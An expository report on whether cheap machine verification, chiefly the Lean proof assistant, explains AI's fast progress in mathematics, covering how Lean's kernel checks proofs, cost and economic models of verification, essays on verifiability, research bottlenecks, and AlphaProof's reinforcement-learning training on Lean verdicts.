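# Mathematics and formal proof as a test of whether cheap verification speeds automation

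## Formal proofs, Lean and the difference between finding and checking

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step. Most mathematicians have never written one. They write informal proofs, in ordinary prose and symbols, for other mathematicians to judge. Programs that check formal proofs have existed for decades, but for most of that time their users were a small group of specialists, because turning a prose proof into a formal one could take years. AI has changed this quickly. According to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the formal language Lean, a Google DeepMind system that wrote its proofs in Lean reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations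 of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

One explanation of this speed is that a machine can check a mathematical answer with very little time and computation, so an AI system can try, fail and learn many times without waiting for a person. If this is right, machines should take over jobs where a program can check the result earlier than jobs where checking needs a laboratory or years of waiting. But mathematics differs from other work in other ways too, and it isn't obvious that easy checking explains the speed. Judging whether it does requires knowing how mathematicians decide that a proof is right and what exactly the machine checks.

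### How mathematicians accept an informal proof

*Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, a set of short essays from January 2024 by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, contrasts the two definitions of proof that mathematicians work with. In theory, a proof is a sequence of deductions from axioms by fixed rules, but in practice it is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. The usual way to reconcile the two is to treat the informal proof as evidence that someone with enough patience could write out the formal one.

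The educated readers are mainly the one or more referees who read the paper for a journal, but they also include colleagues who hear the argument in seminars and people who later try to use the theorem for something else. A mistake that the referees miss tends to come out later, when someone relies on the result. Most mistakes turn out to be small ones that the author can repair.

Some errors in published proofs are serious, and some last a long time. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about a large class of functions on the complex plane. Mathematicians relied on it for about half a century before Duval noticed a flaw. Rempe and Sixsmith then showed that a key step is false, with a counterexample as simple as e^z + z, and that Baker's approach can't be patched. Bayer and colleagues recount that the pair also had to list the papers that depended on Baker's work. The main results of some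 of these papers, which are up to 35 years old, are now open questions again. Several later authors had found the faulty method useful and extended it to new problems. In the same collection, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about one third of refereed papers have significant errors. That is one person's estimate, and it counts bad proofs of true theorems as well as false theorems, so it doesn't measure how much published mathematics is wrong.

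No researcher can verify every result that new work needs, because a modern paper cites results that cite other results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this the "trust bottleneck" and describes how mathematicians fall back on authors they know and journals they trust. The algebraist Efim Zelmanov, another contributor to the 2024 essays, describes far-reaching theorems with proofs that have been around for quite a while but that only their authors would say they understand in full detail.

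### What Lean does with a proof

The idealised definition of proof is about a hundred years old. In David Hilbert's version, as restated in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies the new statement". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who tried to submit an article in that form. Such proofs are too long, because an argument that takes a line of prose can take a great many formal steps.

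Proof assistants are programs that make formal proofs practical to write. A person or an AI system writes instructions that are closer to ordinary mathematics, and the software fills in the small steps and checks them. Well-known proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar, but Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians. Most of the AI work discussed below uses Lean.

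A theorem in Lean has a formal statement, which is the claim itself, and a proof. Authors usually build the proof with tactics, short commands such as "split this goal in two". Lean runs the tactics and assembles from them a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof in Lean's bare core language. The proof term then goes to the kernel, a small program whose only job is to accept or reject it. Here is a complete theorem, a simplified relative of the first example in the *Tactics* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, a standard textbook:

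```
theorem both (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) : B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact b
  exact a
```

The first line is the statement. A and B can be any two propositions, `a` stands for a proof of A, `b` stands for a proof of B, and the claim, after the last lone colon, is "B and A". The kernel can check only that this is a grammatical proposition, not that it is the one the author meant to state.

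The second line is a tactic that applies the rule for "and": to prove "X and Y", prove X and prove Y separately. It replaces the one goal with two, B and then A. The third line closes the goal B with `b`, and the fourth closes the goal A with `a`. The kernel never sees any of these three lines. It receives only the proof term that they produced:

```
fun A B a b => And.intro b a
```

The kernel computes what this expression proves. In the statement, `b` is a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of their conjunction, in the same order, so the expression proves "B and A". The kernel compares this with the statement and, because they match, adds the theorem to those that later proofs may cite. If a faulty tactic had produced `And.intro a b` instead, the kernel would compute "A and B" and reject the proof because the statement has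 the other order, even though a reader would accept the two as the same.

This division of labour is why it doesn't matter where a proof comes from. The tactics can be clumsy, an AI model can have guessed them at random, the part of Lean that runs them can contain bugs, and a wrong proof should still fail at the kernel. Specialists call this the de Bruijn criterion: as *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who write their own Lean checkers, explains it, one can ignore possible errors in the search for a proof and trust only the small program that examines the result. Programmers have written independent kernels in other languages so that each can serve as a check on the others. (Kernels have had bugs all the same, which is a matter for the audits below.)

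Every proof rests on something unproved. In Lean, that is mostly the rules of the core language plus three standard axioms, which working mathematicians use without noticing. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual describes them. `Classical.choice` allows one to pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` allows one to treat related objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number.

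A fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, allows for unfinished work. When an author writes the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean gives a warning and then treats the gap as filled. This lets a team on a long project lay out the whole argument first and fill the gaps later. It is also dangerous, because `sorryAx` can prove anything, including falsehoods. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a finished theorem even when another theorem it relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` guards against this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list is empty for the example above. For a serious theorem, one hopes to see only the three standard axioms.

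### Finding, stating and checking

The talk of cheap verification runs together three costs that behave very differently.

Checking a formal proof takes little time compared with finding one. The best evidence is a timing test on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which volunteers started in 2017 and experts review line by line. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. The library covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for proof checkers, runs each checker on the entire library. In a late November 2026 run, the official kernel accepted all of it in 33.7 minutes, and the fastest independent checker needed 63 seconds. These times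 slightly understate the work involved, because the test starts from finished proof terms and leaves out running the tactics.

Most of the work of proving a theorem has always been in finding the proof, including all the attempts that failed. A formal proof takes further work, because somebody who already has a convincing argument in prose must still spell it out for the machine. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that it took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, even though the theorem already had a written proof. Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into formal code, has begun to remove this extra work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes two collaborators who started in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. Taylor had little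 programming experience and about ten hours of classes. By Taylor's own account, the early code was very poor, but it passed Lean's checks.

Stating the claim formally also takes work, though it took only one line in the example above. The statement of a research theorem may need definitions that nobody has yet put into Mathlib. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, discusses the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. A formal statement of the conjecture, without a proof, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Anyone who wants to know whether those lines match what geometers mean by the conjecture has to read them.

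A kernel can't help with that reading, because it can check any number of proofs against a fixed statement but has nothing formal to check the statement itself against. In the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskręcki (2026) therefore splits autoformalization into two problems: for proofs the difficulty is search, and for statements it is faithfulness to what the author meant. Taylor's practice reflects a similar division. To check quickly that a theorem is correct, Taylor lets the AI write nearly everything, while in what Taylor calls semi-autoformalization, a human guides the definitions and statements. Ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to feel sure that the formal statements were right, but these were Taylor's own theorems in Taylor's own field, which is about as favourable a case as possible.

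A good library reduces two of these burdens. A proof can cite a standard inequality without proving it again, and a statement can use definitions that experts have already examined. A library's size is a poor guide to this kind of value. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of algebraic geometry that the company Axiom released in November 2026. It has about 16 million lines, more than six times as many as Mathlib. Besides its theorems, Mathlib offers definitions that people have read.

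### The claim under test

Verification is cheap when checking an answer takes far fewer resources than finding it, makes few errors and needs little human time. The claim that cheap verification drives automation is partly about training. A proof checker can provide a training signal without a human grader. An AI system attempts a proof, the checker's kernel accepts or rejects it, and the system adjusts towards what was accepted. Checking also helps a trained system while it works, because Lean reports the remaining goal or an error after each step, so the system can drop a bad approach early.

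The other part is about review. Once an AI system has produced a proof, the checker can stand in for the referee. The Simons Foundation article argues that researchers can accept AI-written lemmas, the small results from which a large proof is built, without worrying that the model made something up. If so, trust becomes less of a bottleneck, and a proof by a stranger or a machine can be trusted as much as one by an eminent colleague.

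Proof checkers could speed automation by helping to train models or by replacing human review. These effects need separate evidence, because either could be strong while the other is weak. At the 2025 Olympiad, as Naskręcki notes, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language and human graders, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems formally in Lean. Writing in a formal language was evidently not the only way to get a strong result. A system that learned nothing from a proof checker could still have its output translated into Lean and checked without a human referee.

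If easy checking speeds up automation anywhere, the effect should be visible in mathematics. Avigad and Harrison (2014) pointed out in *Formally Verified Mathematics* that mathematics differs from the other sciences in having a precise language and clear rules of argument, which make a mechanical checker possible. It also has a large reviewed library and a long public list of open problems, so outsiders can see what AI has solved and how long people had been stuck. But mathematics needs no experiments or equipment and has a vast written record to learn from, and each of these would favour AI even if no proof checker existed. The claim predicts fast progress in mathematics, but that progress can't by itself show that checking was the cause.

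People still have to spend time choosing problems, confirming that a formal statement means what it should, and working out why a theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, observes in the Simons Foundation article that journals consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean addresses only correctness. It will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, however uninteresting that is. Zelmanov thinks the purpose of a proof is understanding, so a computer's approval without visible ideas would leave the problem as open as before. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is correct, thanks to the Lean version, but find the prose proof mostly incomprehensible. The question is whether easier checking shortens the whole process or only moves the delay to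 the steps that people still do.

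## Theory: why the price of checking should matter for automation

An AI system that gets a proof wrong 49 times out of 50 is still useful if someone can easily tell which attempt is right. Most arguments that cheap verification speeds automation start from this observation. Writing these arguments as formulas shows how large the effect could be and where it should stop.

### The cost of one correct answer

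Suppose a system makes independent attempts at a problem until one succeeds. Each attempt costs g to produce and v to check, and each has the same chance p of being right. The checker makes no mistakes. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one correct answer is

(g + v) / p

Suppose each attempt costs g = $5 to generate and has a probability p = 0.02 of being correct. Both figures are round numbers for illustration. If a program checks each attempt for $0.10, a correct answer costs $5.10 / 0.02 = $255 on average. If an expert checks each attempt for $2,000, the average is $2,005 / 0.02 = $100,250. The success rate is the same in both cases, and almost all of the extra money goes to paying an expert to read about 49 wrong proofs for every right one.

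The expert route costs about 393 times as much whatever p is, but p determines whether a search is worth starting. If a result is worth $10,000, a search with the program pays when more than about one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, while a search with the expert needs at least one in five to succeed. A cheap checker therefore makes an unreliable system worth running on more problems, without making it any better at mathematics.

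Cheaper checking helps only up to a point. At $0.10, checking is already only 2% of the cost of an attempt, and making it free would reduce the $255 to $250. Beyond that, only better or cheaper attempts help. Factoring is the extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) uses it as the standard example of an answer that is much easier to check than to find. Given the product of two 1,000-digit primes, anyone can confirm a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that. In this case p is so close to zero that reducing v makes no practical difference.

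The formula also leaves out F, the cost of getting the formal statement right. This cost arises once per problem, so the total with a proof checker is F + (g + v)/p. If F is $5,000, the machine-checked proof costs $5,255, still far below $100,250. But the advantage shrinks as the system improves and p rises. At p = 0.4 both routes cost about $5,013, and above that, having the expert check prose proofs is cheaper.

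Later readers push the balance back. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it again. If 20 readers each want to be sure of the theorem, the prose proof costs another $40,000 in reading time, and rerunning Lean 20 times costs $2. (In practice, most readers trust the author or the journal.)

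### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checkers, including human referees, get things wrong in two ways. They reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and let f be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a fraction ps is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

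ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p still at 0.02, a checker with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 accepts more wrong answers than right ones, even though those rates sound good. In 1,000 attempts there are 20 right answers, of which it accepts 19, and 980 wrong ones, of which it accepts 49. Only 19 of the 68 accepted answers, about 28%, are right.

Such a checker is quite good as a filter, though useless for a final verdict. If the $2,000 expert reads only the 68 accepted answers, the total cost is about $141,000 for 19 correct results, or roughly $7,400 each instead of $100,250. For 99% of accepted answers to be right without the expert, the checker's false-acceptance rate would have to fall to about one in 5,000.

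A second check with the same error rates raises the share of right answers from 28% to 88% if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. But two language models with similar training may well accept the same wrong proofs, in which case the second check adds little or nothing.

The problem gets worse as the mathematics gets harder. If p falls to 0.002, fewer than 4% of the answers the same checker accepts are right. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call this the contamination trap. They model a loop in which an AI system generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the system retrains on those. Early on, true results are easy to find and a few false ones do little harm. As the easy results run out, new true ones become rare while wrong candidates remain plentiful, so a once-tolerable false-acceptance rate becomes too high and the system trains on its own errors.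 Avestimehr and colleagues put AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system from the 2024 Olympiad, in the near-perfect regime, where Lean keeps false acceptances under control.

Even a perfect checker leaves two difficulties in their model. One is lock-in. In the simplest version of the loop, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an already accepted answer, relative to an undiscovered one, by e^η, where η is the strength of the training signal. With η = 0.5, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 150. Every accepted answer may be correct, but the system keeps producing variations on what it has already found, and it may never reach results that were within its range at the start. Pulling each update back towards a fixed base model prevents this. (The equations describe probabilities over possible answers and leave out how a neural network actually learns, so they identify a risk without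 saying how common it is.)

The other difficulty is that some results are harder to generate than others. Suppose the chance of generating the k-th easiest result falls off as 1/k^α, with α greater than 1. The number of attempts needed to collect D distinct results then grows as D^α. If α is 2, collecting ten times as many results takes a hundred times as many attempts. Perfect checking would keep out wrong results, but it wouldn't change that exponent.

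### An economic model of what people can afford to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take the reasoning from single answers to all the tasks in an economy. Each task has two costs. The automation cost, c_A, is what it costs to have AI do the task. It rises with the task's complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The human verification cost, c_H, is what it costs a person to establish that the result is right:

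c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the verifier's wage, S is the verifier's stock of relevant experience, and t is feedback latency, the time until it is known whether the outcome was good. Latency is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture-capital investment. It raises the price of checking even when reading the work takes only an hour, because the verifier stays responsible until the outcome is known.

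For example, suppose a verifier with S = 1 earns $100 an hour. A task that shows its result within six minutes costs $10 to verify, while one that takes a working year of 2,000 hours costs $200,000. An expert with four times the experience would cut the cost of verifying the longer task to $50,000 at the same wage. But wages may grow faster than experience, a case that Catalini and colleagues take seriously. If the expert earns eight times as much, verifying the longer task costs $400,000, twice as much as with the less experienced verifier.

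Two thresholds decide what happens to a task. Firms automate it when c_A is below the human wage, because the machine is then the cheaper worker. People verify it when c_H is below a verification budget, B, the most that anyone will pay to know that the result is right. Safe automation requires both:

c_A < w and c_H < B

Catalini and colleagues use the term Safe Industrial Zone for tasks that are cheap enough both to automate and to verify. Tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too costly to verify fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use the output anyway. People keep doing the tasks that are too costly to automate, whether or not anyone can afford to verify them. However cheap computing becomes, the safe zone's share of all tasks can never exceed the share that people can afford to verify. In this model, only verified machine work adds to real output.

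Catalini and colleagues distinguish easy from shaky verification. Verification is easy when checking a result takes far less effort than understanding how the machine got it. Their examples are new mathematical proofs and protein folding, though protein folding is a doubtful example because confirming a predicted structure can still take an experiment. Verification is shaky when capability exceeds anyone's ability to check. They cite the sale of thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the complex mortgage securities that banks traded before the 2008 crash.

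Proofs belong on the easy side only because of proof assistants. For a prose proof, t can be very long. The flaw in Baker's 1970 theorem, for example, went unnoticed for about half a century. Lean cuts t to minutes or less for the argument itself but doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a badly chosen definition. In their model, Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes a mechanical measurement, such as a test that a program either passes or fails. By that definition, running Lean's kernel is part of the machine's work, and human verification is whatever the kernel doesn't check.

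Catalini and colleagues expect that letting AI do the rest of the verifying would lower the measured cost but raise the hidden error, because a checker that shares the AI worker's training also shares its blind spots. They represent this with a penalty factor that they assume is much larger than 1. A proof kernel doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained. Since the size of the penalty and the form of both cost equations are assumed rather than estimated, the model is more useful for sorting tasks into kinds than for predicting how many fall into each.

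### Verifiability as a condition for training

The formulas so far treat p as given. Two well-known essays from 2025 make the stronger claim that easy checking is what allows training to raise p.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

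- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them.

A proof in Lean has the first four properties but not the last, because the kernel only accepts or rejects it. Wei replies that one can average many pass-or-fail verdicts to get a graded score. This works when the odds of success are moderate. At p = 0.02, for example, a hundred attempts give two successes on average. At one in a million, a hundred attempts almost always give none, and the system can't learn anything from a score of zero. So a checker alone can't train a system on problems far beyond its reach. The system also needs easier problems or credit for partial progress.

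Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a program. Somebody has to write the key or the tests first, and writing Mathlib's definitions is similar preparatory work. For other tasks, a solution takes much longer to check than to propose. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

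Ordinary machine learning has to do well on cases it hasn't seen, but a search for the answer to one valuable unsolved problem only has to solve that problem. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has been used, for instance, to look for the smallest hexagon into which 11 unit hexagons fit.

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy writes that the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the job as explicit rules. He thinks the best guide now is whether an AI system can practise the job. Practice requires an environment in which the system can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. AI should therefore progress faster in mathematics and code than in creative or strategic work.

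The evidence in these essays is thin. Wei notes that AI has so far solved most of its benchmarks, which were easy to verify, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers mainly build tests that are easy to mark, success on those tests is weak evidence of how AI does on everything else. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so problems such as factoring don't count against it. Karpathy allows an exception that may turn out to be large, since skills learned on verifiable tasks can generalise to others. If practice on proofs and programs makes a system better at reasoning in general, a field could advance quickly with no checker of its own.

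### The steps that remain

Neither cheap finding nor cheap checking speeds up the rest of the work. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computers that split a job among many processors: the part that they cannot split sets the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to human effort in work done with AI. If a fraction a of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

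speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If finding proofs takes 60% of the work in mathematics and becomes 100 times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5, times faster. Making proof finding infinitely fast would add almost nothing. If finding proofs took 90% of the work, the same 100-fold speedup would make the whole about 9 times faster. Once the speedup k is large, the overall gain depends much more on a, the share of the work that is sped up, than on k.

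Checking is one of the other steps. If it takes a further 15% of the work and Lean also makes it 100 times faster, then a is 0.75 and the speedup rises from 2.5 to 3.9. The remaining quarter of the work limits the speedup to 4. These shares are invented, but the surveys below give some evidence about the real ones.

Amdahl's rule is strict because it assumes that every project needs the steps in fixed proportions. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, relaxes this. In Jones's model a laboratory with a fixed budget can shift money between tasks as AI makes some of them cheaper. The speedup becomes

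(1 − q(1 − k^(−b)))^(−1/b)

where q is the share of research spending that goes on the improved tasks and b, between 0 and 1, measures how hard it is to make up for a scarce task with a plentiful one. At b = 1 this is exactly Amdahl's rule. Jones's main illustration uses b = ½. With 60% of spending and a hundredfold gain, that gives a speedup of about 4.7 instead of 2.5. It still has a ceiling, in this case 6.25.

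Jones starts from figures for the US and other rich countries, where about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Infinitely good machines across that whole third would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI can replace only half of it, because the rest is microscopes, telescopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Large accelerations require AI to take over most of what researchers do. If an unlimited intelligence did 90% of current human tasks, progress could be up to 225 times as fast, but if it did only 25%, the limit would be four times.

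*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for research on AI itself. With L human researchers, unlimited computing power and AI that can do a fraction α of the tasks, research capacity can't exceed L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. For α = 0.6 and σ = ½, the bound is 6.25 times what the researchers could do alone, which matches Jones's ceiling.

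Economists call the scarce steps weak links. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study them across the US economy, including the production of new ideas. If output depends on many tasks and each is essential, output can't exceed the supply of the scarcest task, even if the supply of every other task is infinite. When they simulate a continuation of historical automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. The forecasts depend on some rough inputs. For example, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to determine which tasks machines took over each year.

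Checking is not always the main obstacle to automation. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares economics papers written by AI with papers written by people and attributes about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. A perfect machine check of the execution would therefore leave most of the gap in place. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

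### When more output makes checking harder

Amdahl's rule also assumes that the slow part stays the same size. When AI makes candidates easier to produce, people produce more of them, and someone has to check the extra ones. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, call the resulting backlog of unresolved claims verification debt. They add that good prose and clean figures used to be some guide to reliability but become a worse one once anyone can generate them.

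*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) turns this into a model of peer review in which making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge, even when editors do their job as well as possible. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious it is. When ambitious work is hard to produce, weak researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate strong ones, so scope helps the editor decide where to assign reviewers. When AI makes that work easier to produce, the editor can demand more scope to keep the two groups apart, but checking it takes up reviewers' time. Past some point, separating the groups is no longer worthwhile, and more of the scrutiny goes to weak papers. Reviewers in this model volunteer because their time produces verified knowledge, so they respond by reviewing less.

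If the editor in the model can see quality directly, the same fall in costs never lowers verified knowledge and may raise it. This is a reason to expect mathematics with a proof checker to fare differently from fields without one, though the checker would not help an editor judge a paper's importance.

The recent publishing figures that Achim gathers are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Submissions to Elsevier journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from a large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Most of that decline happened before AI could write a passable paper, and invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of reviews may not have fallen. A drop in verified knowledge also need not make society worse off, because cheaper research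 saves money.

### Four predictions

If the price of checking matters for automation in the way these arguments suggest, four things should be visible.

1. AI should progress faster on tasks where checking is cheap than on comparable tasks where it is expensive. The comparison has to hold other things as equal as possible, such as the amount of training material. Equally fast progress on tasks that lack a good checker would count against the prediction.

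2. With a cheap checker, AI should solve problems on which each single attempt is very likely to fail. Trials should show correct results at success rates of a few per cent or less, in numbers that would be hopeless if experts had to read every attempt. Testing this takes a known denominator, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts or problems failed.

3. Human time should move to whatever the checker doesn't cover, which in mathematics means choosing problems, getting statements right and explaining proofs. Confirming a statement is usually a modest job. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, notes that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long but its statement is short, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also rates this as much less work than checking a proof. Explanation may be a larger job. *Mathematical methods and human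 thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that systems trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check and yield little insight. If human hours per result simply fell, with no growth in these other activities, the prediction would be wrong.

4. In fields without a cheap checker, output should grow faster than trusted results. Papers, hypotheses and designs should multiply, while replications and confirmed findings lag behind. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects cheap hypotheses to move the backlog to the laboratory bench, because the cost of physical tests won't fall without heavy investment. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) expects scientific communities to fall back on cheap substitutes for verification. In materials science, where a test can require long fabrication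 and special equipment, that could mean favouring results that look strong in a few limited experiments.

### What else sets mathematics apart

The main objection to counting AI's fast progress in mathematics as support for the first prediction is that, as noted earlier, mathematics has advantages besides cheap checking. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share. Jones gets this ranking without a separate term for the cost of checking. *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning* (2026) lists other things that sciences outside mathematics require, such as interpretation and an understanding of context.

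The two explanations overlap because in many sciences the experiment is the check. A clinical trial, for example, is the v in the first formula, and that v is very large. So the claim that mathematics needs no experiments is partly a claim that its answers are easy to check. But the overlap isn't complete, because experiments also reveal things nobody had proposed, and mathematics has other advantages, such as problems that fit on a page and require no local knowledge.

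The effect of easy checking can be isolated more readily within mathematics, by giving similar AI systems the same kind of problems with and without a proof checker, than by comparing mathematics with other fields. Philosophy, legal argument and much economic theory also need no laboratory and have long written records, but they have no mechanical checker. If AI advanced in them as fast as in mathematics, easy checking would explain little. But the lack of a checker makes it hard both to train AI in these fields and to measure its progress, so slow progress would look much like progress that is hard to see.

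## Training experiments: AI provers that learn from a proof checker

Ideally, an experiment to measure how much a proof checker contributes would train two identical AI systems on the same problems and give only one of them the checker's verdicts. The published experiments don't do quite that. The evidence comes from provers that companies trained on Lean's verdicts, a few ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does), and competing systems that reached the same olympiad scores in ordinary prose.

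### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The provers use reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way by playing against itself. A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a prover needs new theorems to attempt, and people have written far fewer theorems in Lean than in prose. So the first step is to produce theorems for the prover to practise on.

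AlphaProof is the best-documented example. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They started with about a million problems in ordinary language. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated each problem in several different ways, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

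Many of the translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first answer was right 60% of the time, and in combinatorics only a third of the time. Wrong translations were still useful for training, because the prover can try to prove or disprove them. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose the translator turns "subtracting b and then adding it back leaves a unchanged" into a claim about natural numbers. The claim is false, because a = 2 and b = 3 give 3. AlphaProof can disprove it, Lean can confirm the disproof, and the system learns something about subtraction. When a theorem matters, someone has to make sure its statement is right, but training needs very little of this work.

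A scheduler then picks a statement and randomly assigns the prover to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof works one tactic at a time. Its neural network, which at 3 billion parameters is small for a language model, reads the current goals, suggests several next tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program runs the suggestions in Lean, drops those that Lean rejects, and concentrates on the branches that look closest to a complete proof.

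The system loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, a split into parts that need three and five more tactics scores −6, losing one point for the split and five for the longer part. This encourages the system to break problems into pieces of similar difficulty.

When the search produces a complete proof or disproof, Lean checks it and the network trains on its steps, along with a smaller share of steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The system discards failed attempts. The slightly better network then returns to the 80 million statements, and the scheduler favours those it solves some of the time over those it always or never solves. As the theory section explained, a system with pass-or-fail rewards learns nothing from a problem it never solves. AlphaProof gets round this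 by having so many statements that some will be at the right level, and by giving those priority.

Before this training, the network had trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 steps from Mathlib. The Mathlib stage took about 10 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day. The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the statements took about 100,000 more. The main loop used an average of roughly a minute and a half of chip time on each of the 80 million statements. Human grading would be impractical at this scale, since a person who needed just one minute to judge a single attempt at each statement would have to work full time for more than 600 years.

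AlphaProof solved a growing share of unseen competition problems throughout the main loop, and its search became more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each, which early versions couldn't match even with far more steps. So a system can learn a great deal from Lean's verdicts. Hubert and colleagues didn't train a matching system with a different judge, so their results don't show how much AlphaProof could have learned without Lean's verdicts.

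### Training on one hard problem

When more search doesn't help, AlphaProof can repeat its training process on a single target problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and versions with one assumption changed. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on the variants and the target together. Nobody needs to know beforehand which variants are true, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of any of them.

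Hubert and colleagues tested the system on three sets of problems that they had kept out of its Lean training. The first was miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, from which they had removed false and self-contradictory statements. The second was 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry. The third was 189 problems from PutnamBench, a Lean version of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The table gives the share of problems solved at four levels of computing time.

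| Computing time per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiads | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
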